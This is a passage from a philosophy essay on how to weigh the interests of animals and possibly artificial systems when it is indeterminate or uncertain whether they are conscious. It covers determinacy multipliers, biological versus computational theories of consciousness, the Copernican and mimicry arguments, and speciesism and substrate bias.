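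The remaining principle replaces absolute priority with a determinacy multiplier, a number that increases the weight we give to the interests of clearly conscious animals. Birch points out that we would need a non-arbitrary way to choose the number. He also objects that a reflective bird could use either form of priority against us.

### One mammal and eight octopuses

Suppose a rescuer can save either one mammal or eight octopuses, and each animal faces a harm of 10 units. For simplicity, assume that harms add up and that, if the octopuses are not conscious, the mammal's claim outranks their combined claims.

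| Blocking principle | Weight of the mammal's interests | Weight of the octopuses' interests | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reading and keep to it: F | 10 | 80 | Octopuses |
| Choose a reading and keep to it: N | 10 | Outranked | Mammal |
| Treat all the animals alike | 10 | 80 | Octopuses |
| Absolute priority for clear cases | 10, with priority | 80 | Mammal |
| Determinacy multiplier of 5 | 50 | 80 | Octopuses |
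| Determinacy multiplier of 10 | 100 | 80 | Mammal |

The choice flips at a multiplier of 8, where each side counts for 80. This tipping point is the total harm to the octopuses divided by the harm to the mammal. It would be 16 if each octopus faced a harm of 20 units, and 2 if there were only two octopuses facing 10 units each. Absolute priority has no tipping point, so the rescuer would have to save the mammal even if there were eight million octopuses.

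The amended version of equal treatment also favours the octopuses, because 10 and 80 are not tied. Williams's advice to take a determinately permissible option doesn't help the mammal either, because neither option is permissible on both readings. His theory allows the rescuer to save either the mammal or the octopuses. A defender of the multiplier therefore needs another argument to justify giving the mammal extra weight and to establish roughly how much.

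### Could a multiplier be principled?

One possibility is to weight an animal's interests by the share of admissible readings of "conscious" on which the animal is conscious. Birch does not propose this, but Williams describes a theory of indeterminacy that suggests it. On this theory, truth comes in degrees. For example, a sentence is true to degree 0.6 if it is true on 60 percent of the admissible ways of making its words precise.

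Williams gives the example of a bower bird that wants there to be as many blue things as possible. The bird can create either one clearly blue object, which counts as 1, or two borderline ones. If each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, the pair adds 1.2 to the total, so the bird should create the pair. At degree 0.4, the pair adds only 0.8, and the bird should create the clearly blue object instead.

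If F and N are the only readings, an octopus is conscious to degree 0.5 and a mammal to degree 1. A mammal then counts twice as much as an octopus with the same interest at stake. The eight octopuses together count for 40 and the mammal for 10, so the rescuer should save the octopuses.

But this result depends on how we count the readings. Suppose all mammals and no octopuses have three neural properties, such as a type of cell, a layered cortex and a pattern of spreading activity, and we treat each as a separate candidate for what "conscious" means. The octopus is then conscious on one reading out of four, so the multiplier is 4. With nine such properties, the multiplier would be 10 and the rescuer would have to save the mammal, although nothing about the octopuses has changed. We could also count functional properties separately, such as entry to a global workspace and entry to a short-term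 memory store. If the octopus had three of these and there were only one neural candidate, the multiplier would fall to about 1.3.

Papineau argued that the readings fit our use of the word equally well, so we can't use fit to weight one above another. That leaves us without a reason to prefer one way of counting, though which animals we should save depends on whether we use 1.3 or 10.

Accepting degrees of truth also doesn't commit us to adding up interests in this way. Williams suggests that people who accept them should choose the option that it is most true to call permissible. With one functional reading and three neural ones, saving the mammal is right on three of the four readings, so this rule favours the mammal however many octopuses are in danger. If we instead weight the octopuses' interests by 0.25 and add them up, they count for 20 against the mammal's 10. Williams notes that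 the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, choosing the option most likely to be permissible, is wrong. A doctor should sometimes prescribe a drug she knows is only second best, because one of the two alternatives would cure the patient, the other would kill him, and she doesn't know which is which.

Other theories of indeterminacy don't use degrees. On one, a borderline statement is not true, and on another, it is both true and false. If the bower bird cares about how many things it is true to call blue, two borderline objects add nothing on the first theory and count in full on the second. Similarly, if what matters is whether it is true that the octopuses are conscious, their interests either don't qualify for the higher priority or qualify as fully as the mammal's do. Williams prefers degrees because they explain why the spoon is a better choice than the fork. But the spoon would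 be better on any multiplier above 1, so the example doesn't help us choose one.

### When the numbers are very large

A multiplier that seems generous to mammals may make little difference when there are enough other animals. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) estimate that there are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If an average insect had one-millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, and we owed beings concern in proportion to this capacity, all the insects together would have the same claim on us as ten trillion humans. With about eight billion people alive, the insects' interests would outweigh humanity's by roughly 1,250 to one.

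A determinacy multiplier of 10 would reduce the ratio to about 125 to one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reach a similar figure by assuming that insects are only 10 percent likely to have this small degree of sentience. They imagine a political panel that represents each species in proportion to its numbers, degree of sentience and likelihood of being sentient at all. Insects would have about a hundred representatives on the panel for every one that humans have.

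The multiplier would have to be about 1,250 for humans to match the insects. But a rescuer who used this number would have to save one rat rather than 1,249 octopuses facing the same harm. A single number that gives acceptable results in both cases is hard to find, because any finite multiplier only changes how many indeterminate animals are needed to outweigh a clear case.

Absolute priority for clear cases would prevent insects from ever outweighing humans, but it would also require the rescuer to save the rat rather than any number of octopuses. Another response is to question whether interests should add up in this way. Someone who thinks that many tiny harms can't outweigh a grave one would resist the conclusion about insects even if every insect were clearly conscious. If adding up interests is the problem, a determinacy multiplier is the wrong remedy, because it discounts insects for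 lacking N, while people are troubled by how many insects there are.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify the moral principles that imply this. They report that the philosopher Jeff Sebo accepts a related conclusion in principle: if a population of ants would have more total pleasure than a population of humans, we should prefer the ants, other things being equal. Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion" and gives practical reasons for not acting on it yet, including the high infant mortality of insects, which makes it hard to ensure their lives are good overall.

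### Why uncertainty may need different rules

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch sets out a framework for deciding how to treat animals, patients and artificial systems when we don't know whether they can feel. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is sufficient to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Octopuses, adult insects and all adult vertebrates qualify.

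The framework has three principles. First, we should avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings. Second, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Third, we should decide what is proportionate through informed, democratic and inclusive processes, such as citizens' panels, and revisit those decisions as new evidence emerges. So a cook who doubts that crabs feel pain should still look into the evidence and consider stunning them before boiling them. Birch himself thinks a ban on octopus farming would be proportionate.

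This framework does not need a determinacy multiplier, because it leaves panels to weigh the interests. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that human panels are likely to favour humans, and that nothing in Birch's principles clearly justifies this bias. They also find it unclear how cautious he wants us to be. It makes sense to give up 1 unit to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 10. A strictly precautionary rule might also require giving up 10 units to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 500, even though the expected loss is only 5.

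Both kinds of caution assume some chance of harm. This makes sense when we don't know whether an octopus has F. But if we know that it has F and lacks N, and there is no further fact about whether it is conscious, then 0.5 is not the chance that it is conscious. Williams observes that someone who is uncertain can gather evidence and hope for a particular answer, but doing either seems out of place for someone who knows there is no answer.

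Birch opens his book with the case of Kate Bainbridge, whose clinicians presumed she was unconscious during about five months of unresponsiveness. She later described how frightening and painful her treatment had been, which showed that the clinicians were mistaken. Even if an octopus with F could talk, it could not correct a vet in this way, just as the answers of Papineau's silicon doppelganger could not settle what pain is.

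The two situations also respond differently to small improvements. If someone is uncertain which of two options is better and their expected values are equal, a tiny bonus to one should settle the choice. Williams cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that some hard choices don't work like this. Someone torn between donating to an arts charity and a homeless charity is still torn if one of the donations grows by a penny. Similarly, adding a ninth octopus doesn't settle the choice between one mammal and eight octopuses, because the mammal still comes first on the reading where consciousness is N, and the octopuses still come first on the reading where it is F.

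This contrast would disappear if indeterminacy were a kind of ignorance. Epistemicists think that a vague word like "bald" has an exact boundary that we cannot know. If the same is true of "conscious", the octopus is either conscious or not, and precautionary rules apply to it in the usual way.

Birch acknowledges that his framework doesn't solve the problem for materialists who think "conscious" refers indeterminately to several properties. He sees no acceptable way for them to decide which properties matter morally. But he thinks they can accept the framework for now by taking "sentience" to cover the whole family of candidates. They could then agree with everyone else that a vet should look for a safe anaesthetic for octopuses. They would still have no answer if there were only one dose and both an octopus and a rat needed it.

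In practice, the vet would face both uncertainty and indeterminacy. She might be 70 percent confident that the octopus has F, and unsure whether type-B materialism is true. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, argue that the dominant views about how to choose when uncertain about values can't be applied to people who give some credence to theories on which values are indeterminate. On their view, an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to preferences that are themselves permissible. If the vet may permissibly care about F or about N, she could choose one of these preferences and then use her 70 percent confidence to calculate expected utility. New evidence about octopus brains would change that figure, but it wouldn't settle which preference to have.

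## The view that consciousness depends on mechanisms like ours

If consciousness is the neural mechanism N, only the rat is in pain. The vet treats the rat for that reason, so she needs no determinacy multiplier to justify her choice and is not favouring mammalian neurons for their own sake.

To rely on this reason, she has to show that consciousness depends on a biological mechanism as well as on a function, and that rats have this mechanism and octopuses don't. Several philosophers and neuroscientists have recently argued that consciousness does depend on such a mechanism, but octopuses have most of the mechanisms they propose.

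### Why the function might not be enough

Computational functionalists believe that a system is conscious if and only if it performs certain computations, whatever it is made of. Block questions this in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, first published in 2025. He distinguishes a computational role from its realiser, the mechanism that carries it out, much as Birch distinguishes F from N. A machine can multiply with electronic circuits, relays or gears, and Block asks whether consciousness can also be realised by such different mechanisms.

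Many processes don't occur in a computer that simulates them. For example, a computer can simulate water freezing without anything in it freezing. Reasoning seems different, since a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably does reason. Block told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview that we don't know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. He considers the biological and computational views equally plausible, so his argument gives us reason to take seriously the view that consciousness depends on mechanisms like ours, but not nearly enough reason to accept it.

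*Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, objects that Block assumes consciousness is something apart from what it does. Type-B materialists can accept that assumption, since they don't define consciousness by its causal role. The post also asks which biological mechanism is supposed to matter and how anyone could test the answer. Block agrees that explaining why biology is crucial would take a breakthrough.

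### Which mechanisms might matter

Block himself suggests that consciousness may depend on the way neurons alternate between electrical and chemical signals. The signal within a neuron is electrical, but most neurons pass it to the next by releasing chemicals. He mentions comb jellies, gelatinous sea animals that have an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of life. More complex animals evolved from animals with electrochemical nervous systems, not from the comb jelly lineage. Block calls the proposal a speculation, and the evidence for it is thin. Chemical connections may have helped complex brains evolve simply because experience can easily modify them, which would explain their role in learning but not consciousness.

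Block also separates mechanisms from materials. Our neurons use ions such as potassium and calcium, but he thinks neurons with a different chemistry might work in a similar way, and he would count them as having the mechanism that matters. The mechanism he proposes is very widely shared among animals. SelfAwarePatterns reports his suggestion that theories based on biological mechanisms may make consciousness more likely in simple animals such as insects than in computers, while computational theories may do the reverse.

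Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, proposes that consciousness depends on a combination of two features. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons, and the brain as a whole has large-scale patterns of electrical activity, such as the brain waves an EEG records. These patterns appear to have a role in attention, sleep and anaesthesia.

Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from fruit flies, which have about 200,000 neurons and no cortex. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at a different rate so that a fly's brain activity would reveal which one it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers stimulated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and their own brain waves synchronised with its flicker.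 Godfrey-Smith takes such results to suggest that many kinds of brain can produce these patterns, with or without a cortex. He notes that even *Hydra*, a relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, has them.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks these patterns help explain why a person's experience at any moment combines whatever she is attending to with a background of bodily feeling, mood and energy. We would expect this if all her senses and moods altered one shared pattern of activity. Such an explanation might do what Papineau says correlations can't, and give us a reason to identify consciousness with a mechanism. But any system in which every input alters a single shared state might have the same unity, and having such a state is a matter of function, whatever mechanism produces it. Godfrey-Smith also concedes that Block raises a good question against his view, which is why flickering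 electric lights have no obvious effect on experience if they can disturb these patterns.

Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, reaches a biological view by examining functions more closely. She argues that what a system does limits what it could be made of, and that brains do much more than pass on all-or-nothing electrical signals. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between neurons. Astrocytes, long regarded as support cells, help to regulate the connections between neurons and directly control some behaviour in fruit flies. If we describe the brain's function in enough of this detail, perhaps only something very like a brain could carry it out. Cao claims this only about the brain's functional organisation and takes no position on whether the same organisation would guarantee the same experience.

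Her argument makes it harder to say that the octopus has F without N. She cites William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who argue that philosophers describe mental states in broad terms but brains in fine detail. If we describe both in broad terms, humans and octopuses share pain, but their brains are also alike in many ways. Describing both in fine detail reveals differences in the functional profile of their pain as well as in their brains. An octopus's pain might therefore differ from a rat's in many ways, but that is no reason to think the octopus has none.

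The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the broadest proposal. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he suggests that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial systems become more plausible candidates for consciousness as they become more like brains or living things. His condition excludes no animals, since all of them are alive. Bacteria and plants are alive too, so anyone who doubts that they are conscious has to treat life as necessary but not sufficient.

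### Could the mechanism be one that only mammals have?

These proposals would give a vet a reason to favour either animal over a computer with the same function, but no reason to favour the rat over the octopus. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) helps to explain why by distinguishing three claims, from strongest to weakest. The first, biological reductionism, is that every experience is identical to a biological state. The second is that every experience has a biological basis that is enough to produce it under the laws of nature. The third, which Saad calls the biological requirement, is that nothing can have an experience unless it has some biological state. Even this requirement would rule out consciousness in machines without biological states, but rats and octopuses both meet it.

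The stronger claims don't support favouring mammals either, unless only mammals have the relevant biological states. A reductionist could identify pain with a pattern of activity found in flies. She could also say that pain in rats is one biological state and pain in octopuses another.

The vet needs a narrower theory, such as a version of the workspace theory that requires a particular kind of neuron in a mammalian cortex. Saad notes that some formulations of the workspace theory describe the workspace in neurobiological terms, but adds that Dehaene, one of its main developers, seems open even to the possibility of conscious machines.

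Studies of humans could not establish the narrower view either. Like Papineau, Saad points out that a neural state that perfectly correlated with consciousness in humans might always occur together with a functional state. He adds that there might be ways of being conscious that are not possible in a human brain. Saad is discussing computers, but both points apply to octopuses.

A defender of the narrower view also has to say what consciousness contributes to a mind. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects to views on which two systems could have all the same important psychological capacities although only one of them was conscious. We might expect consciousness to be an important psychological property with some cognitive role. If the octopus remembers its injury, learns from it and makes sacrifices to avoid another, someone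 who says it lacks consciousness because of its neurons has to deny that any of this requires consciousness.

That is a serious drawback, but some people will accept it. Block thinks that consciousness and cognitive access can each occur without the other, and that some simple animals may have experience with very little cognition. But a vet who agreed with him would still need a reason to think that only mammals have the mechanism of experience.

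### Shared mechanisms as evidence

A more modest position is that N is evidence of consciousness, whatever consciousness turns out to be. We know that humans are conscious and that N is involved when we are. If a rat also has N, we can be more confident that it is conscious than if its brain worked quite differently. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel say that Block goes further and argues that similarity to humans, at the right level of functional or biological description, is our only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to anything else.

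The two positions can support the same choice for different reasons. If consciousness is N, an octopus without N feels nothing, whatever experiments on its behaviour show. If N is only evidence of consciousness, other evidence might still show that an octopus without N is conscious. Suppose someone buys a second-hand watch with the same movement as one she owns that keeps good time. The shared movement is a reason to expect the second watch to keep good time too, but once she has compared it with an accurate clock for a month, the movement adds very little evidence.

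Evidence about an octopus can work the same way. If N matters to the vet because animals with N probably have F, she will gradually rely less on N as experiments reveal F directly. She may start out much more confident about the rat and end up almost equally confident about both. If she keeps discounting the octopus's pain by the same amount whatever the experiments show, she isn't treating N as evidence of F.

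She might have another reason for caution, which is that consciousness may be N itself. Experiments that reveal F do nothing to reduce this worry. Suppose she is certain that the octopus has F and follows Block in giving equal odds to the computational and biological views. If the computational view is right, assume that F is enough and the octopus is conscious. If the biological view is right, it depends on whether octopuses have the relevant mechanism. Let *q* be the probability that they do, given that some biological mechanism is needed, and assume for simplicity that any animal with both F and that mechanism is conscious. Her confidence that the octopus is conscious is then:

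0.5 + 0.5 × *q*

If she is sure that only mammals have the mechanism, *q* is 0 and her confidence is 0.5. But if she thinks the mechanism is probably something like electrochemical signalling or large-scale brain waves, *q* might be 0.8, which makes her confidence 0.9. In that case, if the rat is certainly conscious and she weights each injury by the probability that the animal feels it, she should treat the octopus if its injury is more than about 11 percent worse than the rat's. With *q* at 0, the injury would have to be more than twice as bad. Her confidence that a computer with F and no biological mechanism is conscious would be 0.5 in either case.

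So Block's even odds reduce our confidence that computers are conscious much more than our confidence that octopuses are. The calculation also depends on there being a fact for the vet to be uncertain about, and Papineau denies that there is one.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

A well-known thought experiment seems to show that the material of a brain doesn't matter to consciousness. Pober and Schwitzgebel trace the argument to Tom Cuda and David Chalmers. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they and your muscles do the same things as before. You go on talking as usual and report no change. The surgeons repeat the procedure until your whole brain is silicon.

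At the end, you still say that you are conscious and that you never noticed a difference. If your experience had faded, you would be badly mistaken about it even though your reasoning and memory had worked normally. Chalmers also imagines a switch that alternates between a biological circuit and its silicon replacement. If the two produced different experiences, yours would change back and forth without your noticing. It seems more reasonable that your experience stays the same throughout, in which case silicon can support consciousness.

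Block replies that the argument begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether a replacement that left behaviour exactly the same would also leave experience the same. Pober and Schwitzgebel also think it is reasonable to doubt what someone says about their experience halfway through the replacement.

Godfrey-Smith and Cao reject an earlier step, the claim that a chip could do everything a neuron does. A neuron's behaviour depends on the timing of signals along its branches, on thousands of channels in its membrane and on the blood that flows past it. Nitric oxide spreads through cell membranes and affects structures inside. Many changes build up in a neuron without making it fire immediately, but affect how it responds later. A device that reproduced all of this would probably have to be another biological neuron.

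Chalmers answers that the chip need not be an exact copy. Neurons are noisy, so the same neuron could respond to the same input in a range of ways, and a chip that always stayed within this range would be as reliable as the original. Godfrey-Smith agrees that noise matters but points out that neurons also change as they are used. A chip that gave an acceptable response once might therefore drift further from what the neuron would have done. As more neurons were replaced, small differences in timing and behaviour would accumulate, and experience could change with them.

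This is a strong reply to the replacement argument as Chalmers states it. But it removes an argument for silicon minds without supplying one against them, as Godfrey-Smith acknowledges. It also depends on very small differences of a kind found between human brains too. If a millisecond's difference were enough to cast doubt on consciousness, each of us would have reason to doubt everyone else's. A biological theorist has to say which differences matter, and we can't work that out from the failure of the thought experiment.

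We can infer even less from it about octopuses, which already have neurons. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that no chip is likely to duplicate a neuron and conclude that humanlike consciousness may require something very like a human brain. But they deny that this bears on whether other kinds of system can have other kinds of consciousness.

### The Copernican argument

Their own argument is about beings on other planets. They call a property substrate flexible to the extent that different materials can realise it. A cup can be glass or ceramic but not air, so being a cup is flexible within limits. They argue that consciousness is substantially flexible, meaning that it can occur in beings whose basic chemical building blocks differ from ours. They assume that materialism is true, and then reason from three premises:

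1. Over its lifetime, the observable universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

It follows that consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

Pober and Schwitzgebel call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, and they assume a roughly human level of sophistication. This definition covers only what the species' members do, so it leaves open whether they are conscious. The figure of a thousand such species amounts to one per billion galaxies. Some astrobiologists think ours may be the only technological civilisation, but the median scientific estimate in one survey was more than one per galaxy.

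The second premise relies on chemistry. Our bodies build proteins from a set of twenty amino acids, and researchers have found thousands of alternative sets that perform about as well on properties important for making proteins. Other environments may favour other elements. In sulphuric acid, which occurs in the clouds of Venus, living things might have molecules with a carbon backbone that contain silicon where ours contain elements such as oxygen or nitrogen. Complex organisms would probably need specialised cells for sending signals, but Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why these cells must share our biochemistry.

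They support the third premise with a principle that they defend at length elsewhere. Cosmologists assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that we do not occupy a special position in the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, extend this assumption to minds: "Among behaviorally sophisticated entities, we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness." If a thousand species could plan, talk and cooperate as well as we can but only we were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky.

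The principle does not imply that all such species are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel think we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2 percent of them were, but less so if 20 percent were. They therefore suppose that at least 200 of the thousand are conscious, and they think it unlikely that all 200 share our chemistry. If only some sophisticated species are conscious, we should expect the others to lack some important ability, and there is no reason to think that every species with a different chemistry would lack one. It would be another piece of unexplained luck if ours were the only chemistry that could support consciousness.

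### Where biological theorists can resist

Block and Godfrey-Smith could accept the conclusion, because neither insists on our materials. An alien with different amino acids might still have electrochemical signals or large-scale patterns of electrical activity. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to a view that ties consciousness to our particular chemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that beings with different molecules would probably also have different cells, brains and ways of processing information. This is plausible, but they admit it is speculative. Similar mechanisms might evolve from different starting points if they were the best way to control a complex body.

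A biological theorist could also question the comparison with behaviourally sophisticated species. We are special among things that contain carbon, since most of them, such as lumps of coal, are not conscious. The theorist could therefore ask why we shouldn't compare ourselves only with beings that have nervous systems. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that Copernican reasoning applies where we have no independent evidence of a difference. We know that coal isn't conscious, but we don't know whether an alien engineer is. A theorist who thought neuroscience had shown that nervous systems are necessary for consciousness would reject this answer. But the available evidence comes from animals on Earth, and it can show how consciousness works here without showing that it couldn't work in some other way.

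The appeal to luck is more open to challenge. Anyone who wonders why they are conscious must already be conscious, just as anyone who wonders why their planet can support life must live on one that can. If only one sophisticated species in a thousand were conscious, only its members would think they were lucky. Cosmologists allow for this by saying that our position is special only in ways necessary for observers to exist. Schwitzgebel and Pober respond by defining an observer by its behaviour, so that a non-conscious species that built telescopes would count. They admit that if observers have to be conscious, we can't use the principle to determine whether other species are. A biological theorist can insist on this stricter definition, which makes our own consciousness less surprising than the argument requires.

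Schwitzgebel and Pober also consider the philosopher Geoffrey Lee's suggestion that aliens might lack consciousness but have some other property, "schmonsciousness", that gives their lives just as much meaning and value. Schwitzgebel and Pober could then restate their principle to cover any such property. But this would make it much harder to justify giving conscious beings moral priority, because the interests of aliens with schmonsciousness would matter just as much.

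Finally, the Copernican principle is only a default, and a well-supported theory could overturn it. If scientists discovered why a particular mechanism produces experience and others do not, we would have to accept that we were lucky to have it. Block hopes for a discovery like this. Without one, the principle is a reason not to assume that only beings built like us are conscious.

The argument does not show that octopuses are conscious, since their communication and cooperation are far from humanlike. But its authors think it can be adapted to simpler species. If we think a certain level of sophistication is enough for an animal on Earth to be conscious, we should expect similarly sophisticated animals elsewhere to be conscious too. Someone who holds that rats are conscious because of a mechanism that only mammals have would need to explain why animals with different brains but equally complex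 behaviour, on Earth or elsewhere, are not conscious.

### Why imitation is different

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that if we regard an alien as conscious because it behaves intelligently, we don't have to conclude the same about a robot that behaves as intelligently. Their reason concerns mimicry, not the robot's material. Viceroy butterflies resemble monarch butterflies, which are toxic, and this resemblance discourages predators. The wing pattern is a reliable sign of poison in a monarch, but a viceroy has it because of how predators react to it, so it isn't good evidence that the viceroy is toxic.

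A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on doesn't intend to greet anyone. Its designers chose the sound because children associate it with people who do. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that large language models have a similar history, since their initial training rewards them for matching patterns in human text. A person's description of pain is normally a sign that she feels it, but we can explain a language model's similar description by its training to match human text.

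This argument undermines an inference but doesn't prove that the model lacks experience. A viceroy might happen to be toxic, and imitating some capacities well might require a system to develop them. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that later training can make a model less of a mimic by rewarding it for correct answers or for achieving goals. The argument would not apply to systems trained mainly through direct contact with the world.

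The argument excludes different beings than a biological view does. An alien with silicon in its molecules would get the benefit of the doubt if it had evolved its intelligence in the ordinary way, but a living creature that had evolved to imitate signs of consciousness for an audience would not. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether the material of current computer chips is a further reason for doubt. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have reason to think it can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept some flexibility about materials, anyone who wants to exclude silicon has to explain why.

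When an injured rat guards its wound, the usual explanation is that it is protecting an injury that it represents as bad. This explanation applies as much to an octopus that guards its wound. Octopuses can mimic their surroundings to avoid predators, but the fact that people take wound-guarding to be a sign of pain doesn't explain why octopuses do it.

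## The view that species and material are morally irrelevant

Suppose the vet becomes convinced that the octopus's injury hurts as much as the rat's, but still gives the dose to the rat because of its neurons. She is now giving the octopus's pain less weight because of the kind of body it occurs in, not because she doubts that the octopus is conscious. The best-known objection to this comes from the debate about how humans treat other animals.

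### Equal consideration of interests

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet he circulated around Oxford. As Ryder (2020) recalls in *Speciesism*, he asked why we make an almost total moral distinction between humans and other animals if scientists since Darwin have agreed that no essential biological difference separates them. He added that "species", like "race", has no precise definition, since lions and tigers can interbreed. He also asked whether, if explorers found a surviving Neanderthal, we would offer him a seat at the United Nations or put electrodes in his brain.

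The vagueness of the word proves little, because a vague boundary can still matter morally, as the limit on what we owe to charity does. The argument depends more on Ryder's (2023) claim, in *Speciesism and Painism*, that a given amount of pain matters equally in a dog, a robot or a human. He lists the unfamiliar appearance of octopuses and lobsters among the irrelevant differences behind speciesism.

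The philosopher Peter Singer gave the argument its standard form in *All Animals Are Equal* (1989). He begins by asking why racism and sexism are wrong. He thinks equal ability between the races and sexes is a poor foundation for equality, because it would give us no objection to someone who favoured people with IQs above 100, and it would make our opposition to racism depend on the outcome of scientific research. Singer concludes that equality is a rule about how to treat people, which requires us to give the same weight to the like interests of everyone we affect. Speciesists break this rule by giving more weight to the interests of their own species, just as racists do with their own race.

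Equal consideration allows different treatment. Pigs, for example, have no use for a vote. In the version of *All Animals Are Equal* that opens his book *Animal Liberation*, Singer writes that concern for children may require us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may require only food, company and room to run. The vet can therefore give the rat and the octopus different drugs, or treat the rat first if its injury is worse.

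The rule also leaves open whether to add up interests across individuals. Singer, a utilitarian, would, but Ryder refuses to because nobody experiences the total. For Ryder, one individual in agony matters more than a million who suffer slightly. He would compare the rat with each octopus separately, however many octopuses there were.

### Humans whose capacities match those of animals

People often defend giving humans priority by pointing to reason or language. In response, Singer asks scientists who experiment on animals whether they would perform the same experiment on an orphaned human infant. Adult apes, cats and mice are more aware of what is happening to them than an infant is and, as far as we can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. A scientist might reply that the infant will develop further, but a human with severe and irreversible brain damage will not. Singer concludes that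 a scientist who would use the animal but neither of these humans is favouring his own species.

The argument works well against reason and language, which some humans lack, but less well against N, because infants and many people with brain damage have the same neural mechanism as other humans. A rule that favoured N could protect them without mentioning species. It would also protect mice, so it would not help the scientist, but the vet could still use it to favour the rat over the octopus.

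We can test her rule by imagining a human who has F without N, such as a girl who lost part of her cortex before birth and whose other brain tissue took over its functions by a different mechanism. She learns, plays and cries over a grazed knee just as her twin sister does. If both girls have the same injury and a doctor has only one dose of medicine, it seems wrong to give it to the sister because of her neurons.

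The vet could agree and still treat the girl differently from the octopus. She might be more confident that the girl is conscious, since most of the girl's brain is like ours, or she might think humans owe something special to one another. But the first reason appeals to consciousness and the second to kinship. If these are her reasons, N has no moral weight of its own.

### Kagan's dilemma and Singer's answer

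In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), Shelly Kagan argued that Singer had not refuted speciesism. Jaquet's later paper, *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents Kagan's main objection as a dilemma about what makes two interests "alike".

If interests are alike when they make an equal difference to the well-being of those who have them, the principle of equal consideration seems to have exceptions. Kagan imagines two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and the other guilty of a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's suffering matters more.

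Alternatively, interests might be alike only if they are similar in every morally relevant respect. The principle then has no exceptions, but a speciesist can accept it by claiming that whether an interest belongs to a human is morally relevant. A taxonomic chauvinist could say the same about N.

Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that Kagan had misunderstood the argument. By Jaquet's account, Singer adopts the first reading, on which like interests are those that affect well-being equally, and defends punishment as a deterrent to crime. Jaquet objects that deterrence can explain why we should punish the guilty prisoner, but not why his suffering would matter less than equal undeserved suffering. Jaquet also objects that nobody who accepts speciesism could accept the principle. Singer supports it by appealing to the equality of all humans, but a principle of equal consideration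 for *human* interests would explain that equality just as well.

Jaquet's own argument against speciesism starts from the narrower principle that we should give equal weight to the equal interests of beings that differ only in merely biological ways. A property is merely biological if it belongs to the body and entails nothing about the mind, like skin colour. This principle avoids Kagan's counterexample, because guilt depends on what someone intended and did. It also lets parents favour their own children. It would be wrong for a parent to care less about an adopted child's interests than a biological child's, which suggests that a parent's special duties come from the social relationship.

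Some speciesists will reject this principle too, but they would have to give up less to accept it than to accept Singer's. It is also more useful to the vet, because it gives her a specific question to answer, which is whether the difference between N and the octopus's mechanism is merely biological.

### From species to material

Other philosophers extended the argument from an animal's species to what a mind is made of. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, argued that "carbon-chauvinism" is objectionable on the same grounds as racism. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, developed the idea into the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have "the same functionality and the same conscious experience" and "differ only in the ...".

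Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that the principle doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious, and that material is relevant "insofar as it makes a difference to sentience or functionality". Someone who thinks silicon cannot support experience can therefore accept the principle and still give computers no moral status. Substrate bias would mean giving a computer's suffering less weight than a dog's because the computer runs on silicon, even while accepting that the two suffer equally.

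Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) defend a related argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. Their first premise is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a "relevant difference between the two entities that grounds this difference in moral status". Their second is that some possible artificial intelligences "do not differ in any such relevant respects from human beings". It follows that these AIs would deserve moral consideration similar to what humans deserve.

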